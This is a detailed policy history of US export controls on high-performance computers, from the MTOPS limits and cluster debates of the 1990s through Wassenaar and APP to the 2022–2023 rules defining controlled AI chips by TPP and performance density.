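Sources give different limits for 1993 and 1994 because some use the 2,000 MTOPS that Washington chose in 1993 and others use the 1,500 that it accepted after Japan protested. The 2,000 figure was for countries covered by the agreement with Japan. The limit for the countries COCOM targeted was 500, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

The table shows Commerce's general definition up to 1994 and, from 1996, the licensing limit for civilian buyers in tier 3, which included China, Russia and India. The dates and products come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Stanford researchers and GAO.

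| Announced | In force | Limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary machine behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1992 | 195 | None named; supercomputers had recently run in the low hundreds |
| 1993 | 1994 | 1,500 | Engineering workstations, which were passing 195 by 1993 |
| October 1995 | January 1996 | 7,000 | Multiprocessor machines that the Stanford researchers expected to be uncontrollable by 1997 |
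| July 1999 | July 1999 | 12,300 | Server with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon chips, expected by July 2000 |
| 1 February 2000 | By 14 August 2000 | 20,000 | Mass-market chips expected within six months, no model named |
| 30 August 2000 | 30 August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 2001 | 85,000 | None named |
| 2 January 2002 | 5 March 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Intel Itanium chips, expected in early 2002 |

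The limit rose 27-fold in the six years from January 1996, doubling about every 15 months on average. It stayed at 7,000 for the first three and a half years, then doubled about every six months over the 30 months from July 1999. The steepest rise, from 28,000 to 85,000, came less than five months after the previous one.

Faster chips explain only part of the 15-fold increase in the limit from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS. The lower limit was based on a machine with eight processors of 1,750 MTOPS each, and the higher one on a machine with 32 processors of 6,500 MTOPS each. The chips were 3.7 times as fast and the machine had four times as many of them, which together account for nearly all of the increase. Officials had therefore also raised their estimate of how large an ordinary computer could be, which was harder to verify than the speed of a chip.

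The case based on chip speed was strong. In ratings that GAO collected from manufacturers in October 1999, an Intel Pentium III, a personal computer chip, reached 1,710 MTOPS, AMD's Athlon reached 2,130 and Motorola's G4 reached 2,469. The Athlon and G4 each exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS threshold on their own, so American companies had to notify the government before selling some single-processor computers to a civilian buyer in China, and they needed a licence if the buyer was military.

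Eight of Intel's Pentium III Xeon server processors together rated 8,983 MTOPS, well above the civilian limit in force until that July. Intel expected the next Xeon to reach 6,250 with four processors and 12,251 with eight. Officials set the new limits just above those figures, at 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian buyers.

The limits also applied mainly to complete computers. American companies could send processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian users in China and Russia without a licence, and the United States generally did not control the circuit boards, memory cards and other parts for four- and eight-processor machines. So a civilian buyer could legally import the parts for a computer that would have needed a licence if an American company had shipped it assembled.

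GAO doubted that this made eight-processor computers uncontrollable. They had been on the market only since the summer of 1999, and three of the largest companies selling them said that customers had to return to the seller to have a Pentium III modified before they could add it. The Defense Department claimed that four- and eight-processor machines would sell in the millions, but an industry study the department itself had used forecast that about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines would be sold in 2000. Most would go to buyers in the United States and allied countries with similar controls.

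Few buyers in tier 3 countries sought computers near the limit. The computers that the US government approved for those countries between November 1997 and August 1999 averaged 3,568 MTOPS. Exports above the limit required a review but were often approved, and the government licensed some much faster machines, including a 24,750-MTOPS computer for China.

### Six months' wait for a new level

The President could raise the licensing limit at once, but the six-month wait in the 1997 law applied to the separate notification level. In a market where ordinary machines could double in speed within a year or so, each new notification level was out of date almost as soon as it took effect:

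- President Clinton announced a level of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, and it took effect in January 2000. On 1 February he announced that it would rise to 12,500.
- The 12,500 level took effect on 14 August 2000. Sixteen days later he announced 28,000.
- The 28,000 level took effect on 26 February 2001. By then he had already announced a licensing limit of 85,000.

For the last four months of 2000, an exporter could sell a 20,000-MTOPS computer to China without a licence, but still had to notify the government first. The two levels confused even the agencies. When GAO wrote that the 28,000-MTOPS licensing limit had taken effect immediately, the Commerce Department replied with a comment about the notification level, and GAO quoted the President's letter to show that licensing and notification were separate rules.

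Exporters had to file paperwork and wait, but the sale could go ahead unless an agency objected. The delay affected only a small part of the market, because Tier 3 countries took about 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997. GAO found no evidence in the President's 1999 report that licensing seriously burdened the industry.

The wait may have done more harm by encouraging officials to rely on forecasts. A notification level based on machines already on sale would be six months out of date when it took effect. Officials therefore had reason to base the level on forecasts of what would be on sale by then, and the companies that wanted looser controls supplied those forecasts.

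In October 2000, Congress cut a waiting period from 120 days to 60. McLoughlin and Fergusson's wording suggests that the cut applied to moving countries between tiers. The dates suggest that it also covered computer levels, because the 190,000 limit took effect about two months after it was announced. But Latvia's move out of tier 3, announced the same day, had to wait 180 days.

### Building a cluster

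A buyer who could not import a fast enough computer could build a cluster from slower ones:

1. Buy ordinary computers, each slow enough to need no licence.
2. Put a network card in each one and connect them through a switch, a device that passes data between machines.
3. Install an operating system and message-passing software. This software lets a program on one computer send data to a program on another. By 2000 anyone could download the Linux operating system and some of the other software free of charge.
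4. Divide the problem so that each computer holds one part in its own memory.
5. Run the parts at the same time. After each step, the computers exchange the results their neighbours need, and none can go on until its data arrive.
6. Collect the finished parts on one machine.

The fifth step limits how large a useful cluster can be. Suppose a simulation calculates conditions at a million points in a 1,000 by 1,000 square. If 100 computers share the work, each calculates a block of 100 by 100, or 10,000 points, and sends its neighbours the roughly 400 values along its edges. With 10,000 computers, each calculates only 100 points but still sends about 40 values. The data sent per point rises tenfold, so the computers spend much more of their time waiting for the network.

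Clusters work well for codebreaking, which involves almost no traffic between machines. They do badly on problems that programmers cannot divide, and on battlefield tasks that need an answer very quickly. The President's report of August 2000 conceded that a small number of applications still needed traditional supercomputers, but did not identify them. If some of these were important to an adversary's weapons, a limit on single machines could still do some good. Industry experts estimated that manufacturers sold only about 300 traditional supercomputers a year, few enough to track.

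For other problems, clusters had become much easier to build. In February 2000 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, judged that clusters of off-the-shelf parts achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best parallel computers sold as complete systems. Connecting the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Programming a cluster was much like programming other parallel computers, and universities around the world taught the methods.

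The network was the one part of a cluster that its builder might have struggled to replace, so some experts suggested controlling switches and network cards. Officials and company representatives told GAO that this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, because many countries made such equipment and it was fairly cheap. The industry thought only the most advanced networks could be controlled, since they used proprietary designs and their owners still needed the manufacturer's help.

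### Clusters of 70,000 MTOPS

In May 1999 an expert committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit for a single computer sold to a civilian in China was then 7,000 MTOPS. Livermore confirmed the cluster figure the following February and warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

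When GAO reported on the controls in December 2000, the limit had risen to 28,000, but the fastest known clusters were still two and a half times as fast. GAO concluded that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop countries of concern from linking uncontrolled ones. About three weeks later, Clinton announced the 85,000 limit, which was above the speed of any cluster GAO had cited.

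The comparison with 28,000 is rough. GAO warned that multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines overstates a cluster's performance, because it leaves out the time needed to distribute work and exchange results. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster might therefore take longer to solve some problems than a single computer with a much lower rating.

GAO also did not show that a country of concern had a cluster that fast. It printed a photograph of one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country, but did not give its speed. Another Indian facility was advertising a design for clusters of workstations with commercial network equipment. The Commerce Department had listed that facility as posing an unacceptable risk of diverting goods to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The examples showed that Indian scientists knew how to build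 clusters, but GAO had no measurement of computing speed at either facility.

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said the necessary expertise existed worldwide, including in China and India. But they stressed that a cluster is harder to operate than to build. A large computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between the computers, their disks and long-term storage. Manufacturers of complete supercomputers supplied software that did this automatically. Without it, the staff of a home-made cluster had to do this by hand.

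This was a smaller obstacle for the countries that most worried Washington. Livermore pointed out that American laboratories paid manufacturers for such support, while India and China had many skilled workers at low wages. A weapons programme with one important calculation to run could also manage without a system that ran hundreds of jobs efficiently. The extra labour would slow the programme down, but GAO did not estimate by how much.

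The President's two reports to Congress in 2000 described clusters as a cheap source of computing power but omitted that some already exceeded the new limits. GAO thought this fact would have shown that the controls were ineffective. The August report also covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that the 1998 Stanford study had found running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that Clinton was about to exempt from licensing.

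### Little competition from abroad

GAO visited companies and officials in Europe and Asia and found that few foreign manufacturers competed with American ones, even though fast computers were spreading. The Commerce Department argued in 1998 that several did.

Only three Japanese companies competed worldwide. Two had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and the third, Fujitsu, reported its sales by region, so GAO could not tell whether it had. A German company had sold a few computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. A British company said it could make such computers but had never sold one outside the European Union. China claimed 13,000 MTOPS for its latest Galaxy computer, though American officials had not confirmed this. GAO was told in Singapore that the country could not yet build high-performance computers.

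GAO concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were "not readily available" to tier 3 countries from foreign sources without restrictions. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries, which is strong evidence because companies lobbying for looser controls had good reason to mention such losses. Federal agencies also had no evidence of secret upgrades.

These findings weaken the claim that controls simply shifted sales to foreign competitors. They are weaker evidence that the controls worked, since China could buy American processors legally and might obtain resold American machines. By 1999 the Defense Department was no longer citing foreign competition and told GAO that the growth in computing power came from American manufacturers and their business partners abroad.

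### The Itanium servers that did not arrive

The last rise in the MTOPS limit depended on a forecast that servers with 32 Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. Industry representatives gave defence officials the forecast and told them that China was the important long-term market, which foreign competitors would capture if the limit stayed at 85,000 MTOPS. President Bush's report to Congress in December 2001 repeated the forecast and listed ten companies as makers of such servers.

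GAO contacted the ten companies and found in May 2002 that only one, Unisys, was producing a 32-processor Itanium server. Several others did not plan to introduce one until 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one, because there was too little software and demand. A market research firm had no record of any shipments in the first quarter of 2002. IT World Canada reported that even Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had not released a server with more than 16 of the chips.

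The Commerce Department did not check the forecast with a formal study of foreign availability. Officials told GAO that this was because the industry had made its case informally, and that the department lacked the resources for such studies. It did look at the manufacturers' websites, but GAO found little there to support the forecast.

Demand in the countries concerned was also small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. The Defense Department said that Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. An agency could easily have kept reviewing 16 applications a year, and American companies were losing few sales.

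The Commerce Department admitted that the market for 32-processor servers had not developed as quickly as expected, but argued that effective controls had to reflect how widely computing power was available. It considered the combination of mass-produced Itanium chips and ordinary network equipment more important than the number of these servers. It quoted GAO's own 2000 conclusion that clusters had made the controls ineffective.

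In its reply, GAO accepted that clusters could provide such speeds but said they were slower and harder to operate than complete machines. Raising the limit to 190,000 let buyers avoid those disadvantages by ordering a complete machine. In 2000, GAO had also mentioned that clusters were difficult to run, but it gave this much more weight in 2002, when it was criticising the decision to loosen the limit.

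The State Department agreed that the President's report had gaps but still thought governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. It said clusters could do the same work as controlled machines in the vast majority of applications. Nuclear weapons designers did not need answers in real time, so they could use slower, uncontrolled computers and wait slightly longer. Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving from large central computers to networks of smaller ones.

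Defence officials disagreed about clusters. Two senior offices, one for science and one for technology security, believed that countries of concern could already build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that those countries still faced serious obstacles and that the controls still worked. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of complete American systems, and advised against using foreign clusters as a reason to lift controls on every class of high-performance computer.

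GAO and the State Department drew opposite conclusions from the same figure. According to the Defense Department, computers of 190,000 MTOPS or less could meet 98 percent of its computing needs. GAO asked how a limit that high could protect the most important computers. The State Department replied that if machines below the limit could do so much military work, GAO should have considered what that meant for keeping any controls at all.

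Again, the best evidence of the harm the higher limit might do concerned Chinese nuclear weapons. In April 2001 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, reported that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers looking for gaps in their programme. But effective performance is usually lower than the rated speed, and China could also reach 10,000 MTOPS with a cluster. The finding is therefore a good reason to worry about Chinese computing power, but it does not show how much of that power a lower limit on single machines could have prevented.

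## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the end of MTOPS

By 2000 the United States was raising its MTOPS limits every few months, and officials had begun to ask whether to keep the measure. They replaced it in 2006, after an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's voluntary successor. Wassenaar's members use common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, including fast computers, but they have much less say over one another's exports than COCOM's members had.

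### A shared list without a veto

Suppose the American government refuses a licence for a supercomputer that an institute in Beijing wants to buy. Under Wassenaar's rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson describe them, it is expected to report the refusal to the other members within 60 days. A Japanese company can still offer the institute an equivalent machine, and only the Japanese government can decide whether to allow the sale. The United States could have blocked the sale under COCOM, but Wassenaar gives it no such power and has no rule against an "undercut", the sale of something that another member has refused to sell.

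Japan would report the sale afterwards. Members submit export data twice a year, in April and October, according to a report to Congress published by the U.S. House of Representatives, so the computer could have been running in Beijing for months before Washington learned of the sale through these reports.

Wassenaar also has no designated target countries. Its members informally agree not to send arms or sensitive technology to certain states, but each government decides how to apply that agreement. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute COCOM's end partly to disagreement over which countries to control. Wassenaar avoids that dispute by not requiring its members to settle the question.

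For computers, the United States lost less than this comparison suggests. COCOM's veto had never covered sales to India or Israel, and Japan, the other leading exporter, had similar controls. The clusters that made the MTOPS limits ineffective used ordinary processors, many of them American, and a veto over allied sales of complete supercomputers would not have stopped anyone from building those clusters.

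### Three reports against MTOPS

McLoughlin and Fergusson identify three reports from 2000 and 2001 that called for an end to MTOPS as the measure for export controls but agreed on little else.

GAO published the first report in December 2000, after finding that clusters had exceeded the limits. It called for a panel of experts to compare the costs, benefits and feasibility of possible replacements. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no documents showing that they were. GAO then suggested that Congress require the panel, but Congress took no action, according to GAO's web page for the report.

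The second report is dated 2 February 2001. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute it to the Defense Science Board, while Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) calls it a Pentagon report released by Delores Etter, a senior science official. The report concluded that by late 1999 buyers could easily get round the MTOPS limits, and that rules written for supercomputers now restricted low- and mid-range servers. It recommended dropping the limits and protecting software written specifically for national security.

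The third came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Technology Export Controls* (2000) announced a commission that June, with seats for members of Congress, former officials and officers, and industry leaders. In 2001 the commission recommended ending all export controls on commercial computer hardware. It argued that powerful computers were not essential for building weapons, and that neither MTOPS nor any other single number could measure the performance of machines linked in a network. Under its proposals, the government would keep strict controls on military software and databases. The armed forces would stay ahead by adopting commercial technology faster, starting with five "quick start" programmes, according to Washington Technology's *Study* (2002).

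These reports were not independent. Etter's office was one of GAO's sources, and the president of CSIS, John Hamre, had been deputy defence secretary. Industry representatives sat on his commission, and their companies stood to gain from its advice. GAO, which had less reason to favour either side, wanted the controls to work and had not recommended ending them.

### The proposed replacements

GAO listed 12 ideas without judging whether any was feasible. McLoughlin and Fergusson added others. The table compares seven of these proposals.

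| Proposal | How it would have worked | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Require a licence for machines with, say, eight or more, so that faster chips would not force a change | Experts had no agreed definition of a processor, and a count was no more accurate than MTOPS |
| Follow sales | Every six months, set the limit at a multiple of the speed of the latest mass-produced chip | Sales data might be unreliable and had no connection with security |
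| Follow the list of the world's 500 fastest computers | Require a licence for any machine fast enough to reach a chosen rank | The list depends on a benchmark, and companies had said they would never agree on one |
| Match the limit to clusters | Raise it to 50,000–70,000 MTOPS and revise it regularly | Officials had no consistent way to choose the level |
| Control interconnects | Restrict the switches and network cards that join computers into clusters | Many countries made them cheaply |
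| Judge the buyer's country by its networks | Consider whether it could connect computers well enough to use them | It could improve its networks later |
| Set a much higher limit in teraflops | Control only the few fastest machines | This replaced one measure of speed with another |

Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, made the sales proposal. Under one version, a company could have exported a new computer freely to tier 2 and tier 3 countries only after selling perhaps 100 or 500 of them in the United States, to prove that it was an ordinary commercial product. The rule would have replaced industry forecasts with actual sales, a safeguard the government lacked when it accepted the mistaken Itanium forecast a year later.

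The Clinton administration based its last increase in the MTOPS threshold on the cluster proposal. In a telephone briefing on 10 January 2001, ten days before Clinton left office, his chief of staff, John Podesta, told reporters that relatively unskilled people could reach 85,000 MTOPS by networking computers not subject to export controls. A Commerce official compared this with 32 Pentium III processors (White House, *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta*, 2001).

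In the longer term, his officials planned to protect software. A reporter asked how this could be easier, since data cross borders more readily than computers. Rudy DeLeon, the deputy defence secretary, answered that the critical ingredients were specialised software and people trained to use it, not the hardware. He also said that nobody could produce such software overnight and that most of it was based on classified data. Podesta added that the government already controlled this software and did not intend to widen the definition.

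So the plan was mostly to enforce existing rules better. The Pentagon also wanted new technical protection, and Etter had told GAO that a program might be designed to run on only one type of machine or to destroy itself if someone tampered with it. But GAO found that most officials and companies thought the important programs were already protected and that commercial software was impossible to control. Better protection would make American weapons codes harder to steal, but it could not stop China from writing its own codes and checking them against its own nuclear tests.

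Two Republican senators, Fred Thompson and John Warner, opposed the CSIS proposal to stop controlling commercial hardware. They agreed that the armed forces should adopt new technology faster, but argued that ending the controls would give other countries "the means to catch up". At a hearing that March, Thompson asked why the government should refuse computers to Syria and Libya if hardware could no longer be controlled (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, 2001). The question was fair, because Clinton had proposed keeping the near-total embargo on those states without claiming that it could keep fast computers from them.

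Robert Bennett, another Republican, replied that France, Japan, Germany and China were making chips as powerful as some the United States had once controlled. He argued that if American companies could not sell abroad, foreign chipmakers would take their markets. His point is consistent with GAO's finding that few foreign companies sold complete high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, since a country can make good chips before it makes competitive computers.

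### Clinton's request and the vote in Congress

The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) said the review had found no "meaningful or effective" way to control computer hardware. Clinton would have preferred to remove most of the controls, including those on tier 3, but his lawyers read the 1997 law as requiring an MTOPS limit for tiers 3 and 4. He asked Congress to repeal the parts of the law that required notice of sales, waiting periods and visits after delivery.

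He also loosened the controls he could change without Congress. He merged tier 2 into tier 1, so companies could ship computers of any speed to South Korea, South America and most of Africa without an individual licence. In October 2000 the Commerce Department had already ended the separate limits for military and civilian buyers in tier 3. Sales of any computer to a weapons programme still needed a licence.

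From 20 March 2001, the notification level and the tier 3 licensing limit were both 85,000 MTOPS. The notice procedure no longer covered any sales, because any computer above that speed needed a licence. Thompson complained that the government no longer had a record of sales below the limit. He added that tier 3 countries bought less than a tenth of exported high-performance computers and that officials approved more than 90 percent of licence applications, so keeping the controls would cost the industry little. GAO told Congress that the January changes were "not adequately justified", because the President had again failed to assess their effect on security.

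Few sales now needed a licence. The Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002) reports that the department approved 32 applications, worth $96.9 million, in the year to September 2001 and denied one. It returned another 39, most often because the sale needed no licence.

Bills in both chambers in 2001 would have repealed the computer provisions, but neither became law. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against a repeal amendment to the annual defence bill. The law's reporting and inspection duties therefore remained in force, although the President could still raise the limit.

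### The release of ordinary chips

The government had meanwhile been loosening separate limits on processors sold on their own. The Department of Commerce's *Revised Microprocessor Export Rules Announced by Commerce Department* (2000) raised the control level from 3,500 to 4,500 MTOPS in June 2000. In March 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised the limit for sales to civilian users in countries such as China and Russia from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS.

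Wassenaar's members then agreed to stop controlling general-purpose microprocessors, because many companies made them and buyers could find them almost anywhere. McLoughlin and Fergusson date the agreement to February 2002. December 2002 is more likely, because the members raised the computer threshold at the same meeting, and the Bureau of Industry and Security dates that change to December.

The American rule followed on 14 January 2003. Companies could now send most ordinary processors, whatever their speed, to civilian customers in China without a licence. They still needed one for states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism and, according to the text on govinfo, for military users and uses in countries of concern if the exporter knew about them at the time of sale. WTTL, a trade newsletter, reported that the Bureau had defined those terms for the first time.

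The government thus revived for chips a distinction it had dropped for complete computers. It was harder to apply to chips because a company selling thousands of processors through dealers might never learn who used them, whereas a company selling a supercomputer usually knew where it would be installed. Under the new rule, a civilian buyer in China faced no practical obstacle to buying parts for a cluster, but there was still a limit on buying an equivalent machine ready-made.

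The limit on complete computers had also risen. From December 2003, companies could ship any computer of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a licence, except to embargoed or sanctioned destinations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of Feburary 3, 2006* (2006). Before then, sales of computers between 28,000 and 190,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries had to meet the conditions of a licence exception.

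By 2004 licensing affected very little of American computer exports to China. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China that year. Applications for licences to export computer equipment, technology and software there totalled $35 million in fiscal year 2004.

### Adjusted peak performance and its later limits

In December 2005 Wassenaar's members replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives vector processors extra weight. American officials and companies reportedly helped design it. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the United States might need an act of Congress to adopt it, because the 1997 law used MTOPS.

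Clinton's officials had treated the law as an obstacle to abolishing the control, but President Bush changed the unit without asking Congress to amend the law. On 3 February 2006 he notified Congress of a new level of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), using the same procedure by which presidents had raised the old limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new unit into American rules on 24 April.

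The new limit was also much higher for many machines. With shared memory, it takes 49 Opterons to exceed 190,000 MTOPS but 481 to exceed 0.75 WT, so the switch raised the limit about tenfold for a machine built from these ordinary chips. For the Cray X1E, a vector processor, the numbers are 14 and 47, an increase of a little more than threefold.

A high limit was easier to enforce. In 2002 the Department of Commerce had found little difficulty in enforcing controls on the most advanced models, which a few companies made in small numbers, but much more difficulty with mass-market machines. Critics of a teraflops limit thought the rarity of the most advanced computers also made controls on them unnecessary, since everyone already knew who had them.

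The 2006 change ended the use of MTOPS to measure complete computers. Earlier decisions had already lifted most of the restrictions based on it: those on fast computers for tier 2, ordinary servers for tier 3, and general-purpose chips for civilian buyers. A control on the fastest complete computers remained, as did the division between tier 1 and tier 3, since the rule published on govinfo moved Bulgaria from one to the other. The rule also renamed the licence exception after APP. The President still had to report to Congress before raising the control level.

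Wassenaar's members agreed to raise the APP limit again in December 2009, 2011 and December 2015, and the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the American rules to match. The first increase was slow to take effect in the United States, where the President did not send his report to Congress until 7 February 2011, 14 months after the agreement, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a copy of the Bureau's summary. The reports for the next two increases were dated 16 March 2012 and 1 June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The reporting duty that the House had declined to repeal in 2003 was still delaying American changes 13 years later, though by months and for far fewer computers. The regulations of August 2026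 still control high-performance computers.

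## How today's rules define a controlled AI chip

In 2003 the American government lifted controls on most ordinary processors for civilian buyers in China, and so gave up trying to control the parts of a cluster. It resumed in October 2022 with one class of processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send certain AI chips, and computers containing them, to China, and officials would normally refuse it. The Bureau rewrote its definition of a controlled chip a year later. In 2026 it added a second, higher pair of limits, which affect how officials treat a licence application but not whether the exporter needs to apply.

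### The October 2022 test

A chip came under the 2022 rule if it met two conditions:

1. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange data with other chips, apart from its working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

The rule gave two examples of speeds that just meet the first condition, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. As with the older measures, the exporter used the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, except when that speed was for "sparse" matrices. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and some run faster on sparse ones by skipping zeros. Manufacturers often advertise the sparse speed, but the rule used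 the lower speed for "dense" matrices.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rated its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A100's links to other Nvidia chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, and its connection to the rest of the server added 64, so it was only slightly above both limits. The newer H100 was far above the first limit, at 989 × 16 = 15,824.

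The second condition reflected how companies train large AI models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results, as the computers in a cluster do when they simulate airflow. A fast chip with slow links is therefore less useful for training.

Nvidia responded within about a month by introducing the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, an H100 with its links slowed to the same speed. Adding the ordinary server connection brings the A800 to 464 and the H800 to 528, both below 600. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a software setting that buyers could reverse would not have been enough. Nvidia said buyers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

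Both chips were legal to sell without a licence because a chip needed one only if it met both conditions. The H800 matched the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which was more than three times the first limit.

### TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, dropped the link-speed test. It kept the product of speed and bit length, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable area in square millimetres. The Bureau had received 43 comments on the first rule, including complaints that it was too complicated, and said the new text would simplify the calculations.

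The table shows how the 2023 limits applied to chips for data centres in China.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to the government |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to the government |
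| Anything lower | | No licence under the chip rule |

In the two middle cases, the exporter could use a new licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter told the government about the sale and waited to hear whether it needed a licence, much as computer exporters did under the 1997 law.

The density test makes it harder to get round the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into small ones. If a company divided an H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be about 19 and it would need a licence. The company would have to divide the H100 into ten chips, with a TPP of about 1,582 each, to avoid the licence requirement, and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

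The next table applies the formulas to Nvidia's published specifications for the server versions of its chips. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers in dense matrices.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Links between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
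| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the new limits. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density was below the 3.2 threshold for chips of that speed. Nvidia used the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as in the H100 but switched off much of its computing circuitry. The disabled circuitry still counted towards the chip's area, which kept the density down.

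The 2023 rule in practice limited a chip made from one piece of silicon to a TPP of just under 2,400, and the H20 almost reached that limit. At a TPP of 2,400, the permitted density falls below 1.6, so a chip would need an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to avoid even the notice procedure. That is nearly twice the largest single piece that standard chipmaking machines can print.

Link speed was not a criterion in the 2023 rule, so Nvidia no longer had to slow the links between its chips. The H20's links ran at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's.

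The definition also depended on marketing. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres was outside the rule if its TPP was below 4,800, whatever its density. A graphics card for video games with a TPP of 4,500 could go to China without a licence, while a server chip with the same TPP and a density of 6 needed one. Above 4,800, sellers of gaming chips could use the notice procedure. These provisions spared most consumer products, but a buyer could still put gaming cards in a server.

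A chip factory may not know the TPP of a chip it makes for a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore gave factories a simpler warning sign, which was an order from a Chinese company for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor). The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, and both use such memory. A factory that received such an order had to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

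The same rule extended the licence requirement to many countries through which the Bureau feared chips might reach China. It also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, because they could set up data centres abroad and train their models there.

### A supercomputer measured by volume

None of these limits restricts how many chips a buyer can combine. The Bureau of Industry and Security had addressed that in a separate 2022 rule on supercomputers in China. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system that could in theory perform 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflops is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second.

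The space corresponds to 400 computer racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet high. It can include empty floor between racks and extend over adjacent floors of a building, so a builder cannot avoid the definition just by leaving gaps.

An exporter needs a licence for a wide range of chips and computers if it knows they will go into such a machine. The requirement also covers items for running, maintaining or repairing one. No licence exception applies, not even the usual one for replacement parts, and officials normally refuse applications.

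The rule could therefore apply to chips that pass the other tests. Nvidia rates the H20 at 44 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so 4,546 of them reach 200 petaflops. Spread across the whole permitted space, that is about 11 per rack, and an ordinary AI server holds eight. In 2024, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell H20s to a Chinese customer it knew would install 5,000 of them in one hall, but could sell the same chips without one to a customer with a smaller system.

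This approach addresses a gap in MTOPS and APP, which excluded computers joined by ordinary networks. The supercomputer definition does not depend on the type of network, although a note describes a typical machine as having thousands of closely coupled processing cores. The Bureau of Industry and Security had reason to worry about machines built from uncontrolled parts, because China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors and circuit boards in the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The US government believed China used both machines in work on nuclear explosives, and in 2015 the bureau put the university on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.

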